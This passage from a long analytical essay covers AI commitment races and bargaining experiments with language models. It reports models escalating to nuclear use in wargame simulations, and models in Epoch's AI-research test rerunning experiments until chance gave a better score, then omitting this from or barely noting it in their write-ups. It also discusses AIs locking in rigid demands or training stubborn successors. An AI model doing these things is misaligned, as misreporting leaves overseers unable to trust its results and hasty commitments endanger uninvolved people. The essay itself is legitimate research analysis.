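Refusing to concede in Payne's simulation sometimes led to defeat, but it is hard to tell whether a player refused on principle or misjudged its chances of winning. Random accidents in the simulation also made some actions more aggressive than the player had intended. Only the player who had the accident knew about it, so the opponent could not treat bad luck differently from deliberate aggression, which is the distinction that a narrow consequentialist ignores.

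A simple test could draw this distinction by offering a model $1 out of $10, with the split sometimes chosen by an opponent and sometimes set by a dice roll. A narrow consequentialist would take the dollar in both cases. An agent that followed Yudkowsky's rule would always take it after a dice roll, but would take it from an opponent only about 56 percent of the time. Refusing the dollar after a dice roll would just waste money.

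### Whether stronger models do better

Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it reaches the outcome with the highest total payoff. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, did so in 72 percent of all scenarios, compared with 63 percent for GPT-5.2 and 46 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The results are slightly different when comparing models from the same developer. In each row of the table, the weaker model comes first.

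| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B** | 77%, 84% | 71%, 87% |
| **Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 30B** | 27%, 13% | 36%, 44% |
| **GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini** | 49%, 66% | 66%, 89% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro** | 18%, 9% | 91%, 79% |
| **Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Opus** | 75%, 98% | 90%, 92% |

In Chicken, the stronger model did better in four of the five pairs, though for Claude the difference was tiny. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it did better in three. This weakly supports the idea that more capable models avoid crashes.

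A high score in Chicken may not be a sign of wisdom, though. Each model played against itself, and swerving usually raises its score. A model that always swerves would do very well on this test, but an opponent that knew this would have a reason to commit to driving straight. In the earlier version of Chicken, such a model would get 3 against a copy of itself and only 1 against an opponent that drives straight. When the researchers paired different models, scores fell by 6 points on average, and most of the loss came from the most cooperative models.

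Greater capability should also help models check each other's commitments. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, even with the programs' names removed. Several smaller models were right only about half the time unless the researchers asked them to reason step by step. But a model that can read a commitment may still respond badly to it, and an AI that expects others to read its commitments has more reason to make them.

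A model can spot a danger and still forecast badly. In one of Payne's games, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make another threat, and lost to a nuclear attack. Forecasts like this determine whether a commitment succeeds, and an agent that has locked itself in can't correct for a bad one.

All the models named here are older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both favoured functional decision theory when researchers asked them. We can't infer from the two newer models' stated views what they would do under threat, so somebody would have to repeat these experiments on them to find out.

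### Playing a role

The stakes in all these experiments existed only in text, so no model lost anything when its imaginary country was destroyed. It is difficult to tell whether a model behaves aggressively because the prompt describes an aggressive character or because it has a disposition that it would also show in real negotiations.

Payne gave the models detailed characters to play. One of the two leaders was described as unpredictable, cunning and willing to take high risks. Some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again, and Claude quoted this warning when explaining why it had to press its advantage. Gemini's remarks about using its unpredictable reputation as a tool also echo the character description.

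The models played both leaders and still behaved differently, so the script doesn't explain everything. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns, while GPT-5.2 never did. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, and their game was over by the seventh. This is only one game per model, but it suggests that similar AIs can still fight each other, at least when given opposing roles.

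GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive under time pressure. Payne recorded the most extreme action it took in each game, on a scale where 1,000 means all-out nuclear war. The median was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It lost every game without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. Payne suggests that its training for restraint sets a high threshold for aggression but doesn't rule it out. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. The result is still a warning about commitment races, because an agent in a race also believes that it is running out of time.

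Models' choices also depend on how a problem is worded. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to their stories, models chose the outcome with the highest total payoff about 11 percentage points less often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. When they removed the story from the Prisoner's Dilemma and left only the numbers, models defected about 91 percent of the time. Some models were much steadier than others, and adding the numbers had almost no effect on Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B.

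Oesterheld and colleagues similarly worried that discussing bargaining theory in a prompt could make a model answer in the style of a game theory text, so they kept that discussion out of the prompt in which the model makes its decision. An experiment that looks like a game theory exercise may therefore exaggerate how much a model would act like a narrow consequentialist in ordinary work. But an AI in a serious negotiation would probably work out the payoffs itself, and might then reason much as it does in the exercise.

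Models might also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues used another model to search the written reasoning of ten models for signs of this suspicion, and found them in well under 1 percent of cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about the private plans in their study, which are also model-written text and may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

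Behaviour that stayed the same when researchers changed the character, the wording and the size of the stakes would be better evidence of a disposition. In the results so far, behaviour has mostly changed with them. That makes it hard to call present models narrow consequentialists, but it also gives little reason to trust that a model that behaves well in one setting will do so in another.

### Letting models choose when to commit

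None of these experiments lets a model decide when to commit, holds it to that decision, and delays telling its opponent. An experiment that did all three would test the early-trap argument much more directly.

An experiment could have two models from different developers bargain over computing time that each needs for a task. In each of ten rounds, a model could study its opponent's past deals or lock in a demand by handing it to a program that it can't change. The opponent would learn of the demand two rounds later. If each model picked a random round to lock in, but held off if it had already seen the other's demand, both would commit without seeing the other's demand 28 percent of the time. A much higher figure, with most commitments in the early rounds, would be a sign of a race.

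The researchers could then remove the delay, or let models withdraw their demands, and see whether the timing changed. They could also vary what each model knows about its opponent. A narrow consequentialist should hurry when it expects the opponent to adapt, and give way whenever it sees the opponent's demand first. An agent that followed Yudkowsky's rule would have no reason to hurry. If DiGiovanni is right, even very capable models with plenty of time to study would sometimes lock in incompatible demands.

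The Center on Long-Term Risk plans tests that would come closer to this. It wants to know whether models endorse irreversible commitments without considering more robust alternatives, including when a user asks for such a commitment, and whether they gather relevant information first when they have the time and tools. The tests may begin with simple chats, then move on to negotiations in which models delegate to other agents, and then to richer simulations such as Payne's.

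The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, so the tests will probably have to be large. If a model made a disastrous commitment in one negotiation in a hundred, a tournament of 21 games would have about an 81 percent chance of missing it. Researchers would need about 300 games for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

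## Which comes first, the power to bind oneself, judgement about it, or the power to do harm

The disagreement between Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky depends largely on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities.

An AI has the power to bind itself if it can make credible commitments about its own conduct or a successor's. It has judgement about commitments if it knows when to bind itself and when to hold off, which includes remembering that a rival with a different idea of what is fair may be binding itself at the same time. It has the power to do great harm if a conflict between it and a rival would be a catastrophe for uninvolved people.

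These abilities can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | What happens along the way | Danger from hasty commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Judgement, binding, harm** | The AI chooses well from its first commitment onwards | Low |
| **Judgement, harm, binding** | The AI is powerful before others can trust its promises, but it knows better than to rush once they can | Low |
| **Harm, judgement, binding** | The AI may do damage in other ways, but it can't lock itself in until it has learned when to | Low |
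| **Binding, judgement, harm** | The AI makes foolish commitments while little is at stake | Low if it can drop them later, high if it can't |
| **Binding, harm, judgement** | The AI's foolish commitments become dangerous before it learns better | High |
| **Harm, binding, judgement** | The AI's first commitments are already dangerous | High |

The two worst orders are those in which judgement comes last. When binding comes first and harm last, the AI can still make a lasting mistake, even though it seems to have time to learn from minor ones, as children do. If it permanently vowed early on never to accept less than 60 percent of anything, it might fully understand years later why that was unwise and still be unable to act on the insight when it bargains over something that matters.

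"Low" here refers only to blunders. DiGiovanni argues that two AIs may each make a reasonable gamble and end up fighting, and this argument applies to every row.

Different AIs will also acquire these abilities at different times. An AI that learned judgement first could still face a rival that learned it last. The wiser AI could give way, which would reward the rival's haste, or resist and risk a fight.

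### Whether judgement arrives with power

DiGiovanni thinks judgement could easily come too late. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, he points out that an AI could gain enough power to bargain over high stakes without being very good at bargaining. It might get that power by designing drugs or writing software, and he doubts that skill at such tasks carries over to commitment races.

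Some remedies also take time to set up. The AIs may have to build ways to verify each other's promises while several of them are gaining power. So an AI could learn what it ought to do too late to make its promise believable.

The opposing view is that strategic judgement is part of the general competence that makes an AI dangerous. An AI that set out to overpower humanity would have to hide its plans, foresee how people would respond and tell real threats from bluffs. A system that could do all this would presumably have considered that a rival might commit first.

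This argument is persuasive for an AI that takes power from people who resist it, but less so for one that earns power or is given it. A government could put an AI in charge of its missiles without the AI having outwitted anyone.

Outwitting people might also give an AI the wrong expectations about its equals. People can't rewrite their own values and are slow to respond, so an AI that had mostly beaten people might come to expect opponents to adapt to it.

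General competence should still prevent the crudest oversights, but even a very capable AI may have had little practice at estimating how far an unfamiliar rival will go.

### A similar argument about self-improvement

The law professor Peter Salib has made an argument about the order of abilities that looks much like this one, but its subject is self-improvement, not commitment races. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, asks whether an AI that could make itself more capable would choose to. He wrote the paper in May 2023 and Lawfare published it a year later, so its examples date from the time of GPT-4. (A copy that appeared in 2026 is a repost.)

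Salib argues that a more capable successor threatens the original AI for the same reasons that a smarter AI threatens people. Suppose training rewards an AI for making paperclips, and the AI comes to value bending metal into the right shape. It then trains a better successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster than bending them, and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips, but the first AI would see it as a dangerous failure that competes for metal.

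In Salib's account, whether an AI would improve itself despite the risk depends on when it acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version, which means making sure it shares the original's goals. He expects easier abilities to come before harder ones. To improve itself deliberately, an AI must know that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue them in unexpected ways, which is most of what it needs to see the risk. Alignment should be harder than improvement, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with the right goals. Salib therefore expects AIs to see the risk first, and to stop at roughly human level until they have solved alignment.

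His reasoning is less comforting when applied to commitments. Improving an AI requires much of the understanding needed to see the danger, but binding oneself requires almost none. A program a few lines long that always demands $9 out of $10 is fully committed. If easier abilities come first, AI systems should be able to bind themselves well before they can judge whether doing so is wise.

Salib also judges how hard a task is by how many people can do it. Most people can understand the risks of AI, a few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. By the same test, making commitments and threats is much easier than handling commitment races wisely. Nearly anyone can sign a contract and a toddler can make a threat, but even Wei Dai doesn't know how a wise agent should handle these races in general. This comparison probably exaggerates how hard they are to handle, though, since people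 often bargain sensibly without a general theory.

Salib has a further reason for optimism that doesn't apply to commitment races. Most of the orders of arrival he considers dangerous are likely only if alignment is easy, and in that case people could probably align AIs too. For commitments, the dangerous orders are likely if judgement is hard to acquire, and that difficulty has no similar benefit.

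Salib's paper suggests one obstacle to early binding. An AI that can't align its successors can't rely on them to keep its commitments. It might train a successor to demand 60 percent and get one that has learned something slightly different. One critic of Salib's argument pointed out that the simpler an AI's goal is, the more easily it can ensure that an improved version shares it. The same should be true of commitments, so the first ones AIs can pass on reliably may be blunt demands with no exceptions.

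Salib predicted that progress would level off at about human ability if it were up to the AIs. That hasn't happened, and current models help to build their successors even though they can explain the risks. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, because companies train the models to do the work they are given. But it shows that a model can describe a danger without acting to avoid it, and models could do the same with commitment races.

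### Where the three abilities stood in late 2026

AI's ability to do harm has advanced quickly in at least one area, hacking. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and that real attackers would also have to get past safeguards and security staff. Two months earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, mainly because their capabilities were still limited. METR also questioned the methods behind Anthropic's assessment, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

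Self-modification is harder to assess. Today's models don't edit their own code the way Kokotajlo imagined. The nearest equivalent is training a successor, which people still direct. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark as saying AI systems could soon design, build and train more capable successors on their own, so each version of Claude might build the next.

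The research group Epoch AI tested part of this ability in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers gave two models 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after the researchers allowed for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Two newer models also failed to match the human method, although they probably knew of it from their training data.

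*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found a similar gap between engineering and research. Agents had six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

Other evidence suggests faster progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speedup. This is compatible with the earlier evidence, because a model can save researchers a lot of time even if it can't run a whole project alone.

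Inventing a better training method is much harder than making a commitment. An AI trying to make its successor stubborn could use existing methods. Oesterheld and colleagues changed how GPT-3.5 responded to threats by fine-tuning it on examples, and agents that can do the engineering work in AI research could probably do the same. The main obstacle at present may be that companies decide what goes into the next model.

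An AI can also bind itself without training anything. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions deploying subagents that must follow instructions others can audit. For example, an AI could give money and a fixed demand to a short program that it cannot change. A rival could read the program and confirm that the demand was fixed.

A rival would find it much harder to check what an AI had trained into a neural network, and couldn't safely take the AI's word for it. In Epoch's test, both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Sol's write-up didn't mention this, and Fable 5's mentioned it only in passing. So most of the commitments that AIs can already make credible are crude.

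We have the least evidence about judgement. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk made what it called an anecdotal observation that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining that leave every party at least as well off. This was true even when researchers gave the models a lot of background, though they could help with some conceptual tasks. The observation predates the OpenAI models that broke into AISI's network, and a model might be bad at this theory but sensible about when to commit. Experiments in which models play bargaining games don't settle whether models have good judgement about commitment either.

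The Center thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special effort by people. It is not confident, partly because nobody knows whether general progress will make models better at reasoning carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. It also worries that AIs might adopt these improvements only after a conflict has started.

On this evidence, AIs can already bind themselves in simple ways, and their ability to do harm is growing quickly. That looks more like one of the dangerous sequences than a safe one. However, a few researchers' impressions of models from early 2026 are weak evidence that their judgement lags behind.

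### A system with no equals

The order of the three abilities might not matter if one AI became so much stronger than everyone else that, as Kokotajlo concedes, it had little need to bargain.

Even a 95 percent chance of winning a fight would not remove an AI's reason to commit first. In an earlier example, two equally strong AIs wanted the same 100 units, and a fight would have destroyed 20 of them. If one AI instead has a 95 percent chance of winning, it expects 0.95 × 80 = 76 units from a fight, and its rival expects 4. The stronger AI can now claim much more, but both would still prefer any split that gives it between 76 and 96 units. They therefore have 20 units left to argue over, as many as when they were equally strong, and each can still try to get them by committing first.

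The race becomes pointless only when the stronger AI can win a fight with little loss. If a fight would destroy just 1 unit of value, the two sides have only 1 unit to bargain over. An AI could be certain to defeat a nuclear-armed government and still have a lot to lose from the war.

It is also unclear whether any AI will get so far ahead. One source of rivals is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by August 2026 these models were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models had been four months earlier. AISI had put the gap at six to ten months in 2025. It warns, however, that open models may not keep up with the latest jumps in ability. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre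 expects open-weight models to reach the level of the December result during 2027.

However, a lead of a few months could become more valuable. If AI research moves twice as fast as it used to, the leader makes as much progress in four months as it once made in eight. A lead that keeps growing might eventually let the leader win with few losses. Even a temporary lead could help, because the leading AI might acquire judgement before it had any serious rival.

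Salib expects the first AI that can improve itself to be alone, perhaps with a few others close behind, and notes that a single AI has no trouble coordinating with itself. But by his own argument, a lone AI could create its rivals. If it wants to maximize the amount of metal it bends itself, an exact copy will want to maximize the amount the copy bends, and the two will compete. A successor that has learned slightly different goals is also a rival, and the AI and its successor may each have a reason to act against the other first.

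Even an AI with no rivals on Earth would leave Kokotajlo's more speculative worry about acausal bargaining with distant agents.

### Measuring the order over successive models

To find out which ability comes first, researchers would need to measure all three in each new model and see which passes a threshold first. A partial measure of the power to do harm already exists. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts would take. It calls such measures inexact, but they show trends.

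The Center on Long-Term Risk is developing a benchmark that could do part of this for judgement. For instance, it will test whether a model can spot where a document uses a concept carelessly, tell a good objection from one that only sounds good, and reproduce unpublished results about safe Pareto improvements. These are research skills, so we would also need tests of what models do when they have a chance to commit.

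To test the power to bind oneself, researchers could ask each model to train a small successor that holds out for a given share. A second team would then try to argue or train the successor out of its demand, to measure how firm the commitment is. To measure how credible it is, a rival model would examine the successor's files, mixed with those of successors that only pretend to be committed, and try to identify the real commitments.

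An AI probably needs a much higher success rate to judge commitments safely than to be dangerous. An AI that succeeds in only 10 percent of its attacks has about a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. An AI that judges commitments well 90 percent of the time has the same chance of making at least one bad commitment in ten opportunities, and a single bad commitment may be enough to cause disaster if it is permanent. If success rates at both tasks rose together over four generations of models, from 10 percent to 50, 90 and 99 percent, the first generation would already be dangerous, but even the fourth would make a serious mistake about one time in a hundred. So AIs can become dangerous before their judgement is good enough, even if both abilities improve at the same rate.

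The two abilities also call for different tests. To measure the ability to do harm, researchers should find out the most a model can do when it tries. To measure judgement, they should look at what it does unprompted, in a hurry, or when a user asks it to make a rash commitment. A model that explains commitment races well in an exam may not think of them during a negotiation.

Researchers would have to test often, because capabilities can change within months. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed AISI's hardest network test every time, but by November GPT-6.2 Astra was passing it every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to pass. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI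 research are also becoming harder to measure.

If models from several developers passed the higher threshold for judgement before the lower threshold for harm, that would be good evidence for Yudkowsky's side. If models kept getting better at hacking and research while their judgement about commitments stayed much the same, DiGiovanni's concern would look justified. Testing only public models could be misleading, because companies have stronger models they haven't released. Researchers would need to test those models before a company used them to develop their successors, since that work could give the models their first chance to build in a lasting commitment.

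## Whether a hasty commitment can be delayed, softened or undone

An AI that binds itself too early does lasting harm only if the commitment takes effect, stays in force and leads to a ruinous fight. If the AI could postpone the commitment, revise it later or make the fight less destructive, it wouldn't need to be wise from the start. Researchers have proposed ways to do each of these, but most depend on how other agents respond, and their problems usually come from that dependence.

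### Postponing thoughts about rivals

Kokotajlo suggests that a young AI could make one cautious change to itself and put off the rest. It would keep learning about the world, mathematics and bargaining, but it wouldn't think in detail about what hostile agents might do until it had found bargaining strategies with good properties. The AI can safely keep learning about everything else if only knowledge about rivals is dangerous.

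Human developers can wait too, by leaving the choice of bargaining strategy to wiser AIs. DiGiovanni agrees, and thinks people should meanwhile make sure that failed negotiations won't be catastrophic.

The difficulty is that learning about bargaining also teaches an agent about its rivals. Soto points out that even basic reasoning about incentives does this. An AI that works out why a bold demand tends to succeed has also learned what a clever opponent is likely to demand from it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* relies on a similar separation, and Lee came to worry that an agent might imagine its rival accurately by accident. Soto allows that agents might learn which subjects are usually safe to think about, and that people could teach a young AI some of these first.

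Waiting also seems easier in acausal bargaining than on Earth. An AI can choose not to simulate a distant civilization, but it can't easily avoid learning that a nearby AI has claimed half of the local electricity supply. It would need to have decided beforehand how to respond to such news, which is the decision it was trying to postpone.

### Commitments with a waiting period

The boomerang protocol adds a delay to the system where agents register their commitments, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ends, the agent submits an encrypted final decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, which nobody can read yet and the agent can't change. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's only if the other's waiting period ends first.

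In the proposal's version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who swerves loses 20, and a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10. Alice commits to driving straight, and a second later Bob does the same without having seen her commitment. Normally they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can decide to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. She keeps hers and he swerves.

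Bob could instead refuse to withdraw whatever Alice does. She can't read his decision in time to react, so refusing helps him only if she predicts it. With these payoffs, she does better to withdraw if she thinks the chance that he will refuse is above about 27 percent. A driver with a reputation for ruthlessness could therefore still win despite committing second. Anonymity would prevent this, but it would also destroy the good reputations that help agents cooperate.

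The waiting period also gives the drivers time to find a better deal. Bob might offer to stop, declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1 if she stops too. She would then get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20. An extra rule lets her withdraw on condition that he keeps to the deal.

Several of the rules exist only to prevent new races. If agents could end the waiting period early, they would race to do so. They would also race to submit their final decisions if they could do that immediately, because a quick decision suggests that the agent won't back down. The first race remains because registering first is still an advantage, but Bob now loses 20 instead of 100 if he registers second.

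The protocol's greatest weakness is that agents can make commitments outside it. An AI that rewrites its own values doesn't have to register the change with anybody. The protocol would therefore work better for contracts and payments than for the private self-modification that worries Kokotajlo. Agents would probably accept such rules more readily before they knew which of them could gain from ruthless commitments, so the rules would have to be agreed on early.

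### Exceptions to a commitment

An AI might demand 60 percent of a resource but make an exception if it finds that its rival has made an incompatible demand. As with the revocable demands mentioned earlier, the rival can exploit the exception. If the AI will settle for whatever is left, the rival can ask for 90 percent. If it will settle for no less than 40, the rival can ask for 60. The AI's real demand is then 40 percent, and it has the usual reasons to raise that figure and fix it early, so choosing the exceptions brings back the race.

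An agent also has to foresee what the exceptions should cover. The exception "If I commit second, I swerve" is clear enough in Chicken, which has only two moves. In a dispute over a power grid, the agent may not easily see which of a rival's many commitments conflict with its own.

One commenter proposed committing to a procedure instead of a demand. When two agents met, they would agree on a description of their situation and then apply a rule such as the Nash bargaining solution. Kokotajlo thought this might be reasonable, though he had many questions about the details. He thought agents might still race over their other commitments. And if the agents chose their rules before they met, they might choose different ones, such as Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky.

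### Possibilities the agent never considered

An updateless agent's prior may leave out an important possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish being unsure about a possibility from never having thought of it. A closed-minded agent sticks to its policy when a new possibility occurs to it. An open-minded agent works out what probability it should have assigned to that possibility at the outset, and switches to the policy that would then have looked best.

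In one example, Alice plays Chicken against an opponent who can predict her perfectly. She gets 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She plans to go straight whatever happens, expecting the opponent to foresee this and swerve, but the opponent goes straight. It then occurs to her for the first time that some opponents go straight no matter what. If she thinks she should have given such opponents a probability above 10 percent, she does better to swerve.

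An ordinary opponent can exploit this by going straight just to give her the idea. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always be safe from this trick while following the policy its improved prior recommends. They would rather accept some exploitation than ignore what the agent has realized.

How well this works depends on the new probability. If Alice puts it at 50 percent when only 1 percent of opponents are stubborn, she will always swerve for an opponent who goes straight. Ordinary opponents will take advantage of this, so she will lose 1 every time, while a closed-minded Alice would lose only 0.1 on average. But if 30 percent of opponents are stubborn, the closed-minded Alice loses 3 on average and the open-minded one still loses only 1.

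Macé and colleagues leave open how agents should set their probabilities when they think of a new possibility. A popular rule keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same, but it doesn't determine how much probability to give the new possibility. Two AIs could therefore think of the same thing at the same moment and draw different conclusions.

Kokotajlo objected that races would continue as long as agents could influence what others became aware of. A threatener could reveal the threat and wait for the open-minded agent to give in. A defender of the idea replied that this gives others a reason to reveal only things the agent would have wanted to know from the start.

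Open-mindedness is a good remedy for oversights. An AI that committed to the Nash bargaining solution without having heard of Kalai-Smorodinsky would want to know about opponents who use it. But an AI that knew both solutions and gambled on Nash has nothing new to discover, so being open-minded won't change its demand. A change of mind also can't reverse what the AI has already done, such as handing its demand to a program it can't alter.

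An open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest that a fixed policy may be easier for others to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

### A constraint against exploitation

Kokotajlo's proposed check for exploitation, described earlier, doesn't require a complete theory of bargaining. But an adversary with a copy of the AI could search for demands the check misses. Kokotajlo suggests that the AI could count anything found by such a search as exploitation, though this helps only if the AI knows that somebody has a copy. He would also let the AI improve the check through moral reasoning, while applying the check to that reasoning so that nobody could argue the AI into leaving a loophole. The ability to improve the check would suit an immature agent, whose first idea of exploitation is likely to be crude.

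As described earlier, DiGiovanni objects that an exploiter may have adopted an equally rigid rule against compromise. The constraint then prevents the exploiter from profiting, but it does not prevent the two agents from fighting. Kokotajlo accepts that if enough agents have already committed to hurting anyone who resists, resisting may do more harm than good.

Two well-meaning AIs could have the same problem. In Kokotajlo's story of the AIs that went to war over different definitions of bullying, each AI was in effect applying this kind of check. DiGiovanni thinks agents with such constraints need a failsafe for when their demands clash, and his best guess is some form of safe Pareto improvement.

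### Safe Pareto improvements

Safe Pareto improvements leave every agent at least as well off whatever their original strategies were, so the agents don't have to agree on what is fair. In the usual examples, they still make the same demands, but a failure to agree does less damage.

A surrogate goal is one way to make a commitment to carry out a threat less harmful. Suppose that B threatens to destroy A's factory unless A pays 20, that carrying out the threat would cost B 10, and that A gives in 80 percent of the time. On average, B gets 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14. A then builds a successor that also dislikes some harmless event, such as B burning its own money, and gives in to threats of that event equally often. If burning the money costs B only 9, B gets 14.2 on average by threatening that instead. When the successor refuses, B burns the money and the factory survives.

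For this to work, B must believe that the successor will give in as often as A would have. If B doubts this, A may need to choose an event that is even easier for B to bring about, to make up for the risk.

Another example is simulated conflict, in which the agents bargain as before but, if they fail to agree, simulate a war and honour the result. Single combat between champions is a rough historical precedent. In the earlier dispute over 100 units, each AI expected 40 from a fight that destroyed 20. If they only simulate the fight, nothing is destroyed and each expects 50.

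However, making the fight harmless also makes greedy demands less risky. In another earlier example, an AI could safely ask for 50 units or gamble on asking for 90. When a fight would have left it with nothing, the gamble needed a 56 percent chance of success to be worthwhile. If a failed gamble instead leads to a simulated war worth 50 units on average, any chance of success makes the gamble worthwhile. An opponent that foresees this may refuse to take part in the simulation.

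DiGiovanni describes two conditions that might reassure the opponent. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the opponent hadn't taken part. Foreknowledge independence is stricter and requires the agent to make the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the opponent wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60 percent whether or not the opponent takes part, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known beforehand that the opponent wouldn't, meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

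### Renegotiating the doomsday device

In the earlier example of two agents negotiating over a successor's values, A demands 50 percent, and B demands 80 percent with a doomsday device as its threat. Each could add a clause to its program saying that if talks fail, and the other has a similar clause, they will both try to take over without using doomsday devices. The demands stay at 50 and 80 percent. What happens when they clash depends on who has added the clause:

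| | B has no clause | B has the clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A has no clause** | Doomsday device | Doomsday device |
| **A has the clause** | Doomsday device | Contest without the device |

Adding the clause never makes either agent worse off, as long as it doesn't lead the other to demand more. (A takeover contest could still be terrible for everyone else, since the improvement is guaranteed only for the agents doing the bargaining.)

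The agents might still disagree over what should replace the conflict. If A would win a war 70 percent of the time, it may insist on a lottery with those odds while B insists on a coin toss. In 2024 DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proved that, under certain assumptions, each agent has its own reasons to adopt clauses that avoid this problem.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* illustrates the result with two countries that want a territory worth 100. If they can't agree on how to divide it, they go to war and each loses 50. Each country's program lists the outcomes it would accept in place of war. The first country's list includes every outcome in which the second gets 0 and the first gets anything from 0 to 100, and the second country's list includes the reverse. Both lists therefore include the outcome in which each country gets 0, which they could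 achieve by leaving the territory empty.

Offering these outcomes is safe because the second country gets no more from them than it would by surrendering the whole territory, so it has no reason to provoke a breakdown to get them. In general, no party ends up worse off than under the efficient deal it likes least. Yudkowsky's stepwise procedure gives the same guarantee if everyone uses it, but he didn't prove that each agent would choose to. Clippy, the AI that refused the stepwise procedure because it expected its opponent to back down, could keep its high demand and still add this clause.

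The guarantee only saves each country 50 and doesn't ensure that anyone gets to use the territory. Even so, it makes demanding everything somewhat more tempting. A country that could safely get half would take that gamble if it saw more than a 50 percent chance of success, compared with 67 percent when failure meant war.

The proof also needs assumptions that immature AIs might not meet:

- **Simultaneous commitment:** Each agent commits independently, and either thinks its choice is no evidence about the other's or ignores that evidence. Two similar AIs that follow functional decision theory might not do this. DiGiovanni says that unpublished work suggests the main argument doesn't need the assumption, but this still needs checking.
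- **No punishment:** Neither agent expects the other to bargain harder because it has offered a fallback. An agent can discourage this by withholding the fallback from anyone who does. But opponents might rely on a crude signal, such as whether an agent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and press harder on those that do.
- **Verifiable counterfactuals:** Each agent can check how the other's program would have responded to different programs. This may be the hardest requirement for AIs whose commitments are buried in a neural network. If an AI handed all its bargaining to a successor with a surrogate goal, its opponent might only need to verify the goal.

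### Promises that others can check afterwards

Some safe Pareto improvements don't require anyone to inspect an agent's reasoning. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check by watching what the players do, so contracts or the fear of losing one's reputation could enforce them.

The simplest kind is a promise not to take certain actions. In one example, Alice is a contract lawyer who can hide loopholes in the fine print. Bob protects himself by insisting on a simple contract, which is worse for both. If Alice can credibly promise to leave out loopholes, Bob will accept a more flexible contract. Each is then one point better off, whatever the two would have demanded.

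Another kind uses what the paper calls a token game. Two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can claim it by announcement or by sending its navy. Instead of acting, each writes its choice on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. They have agreed beforehand on a lottery for each case, which decides what they will actually do. The payoffs, which for the token game are averages over the lottery, are as follows, with the first country's given first:

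| Choices | Acting directly | Token game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Both announce** | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| **Only the first sends its navy** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
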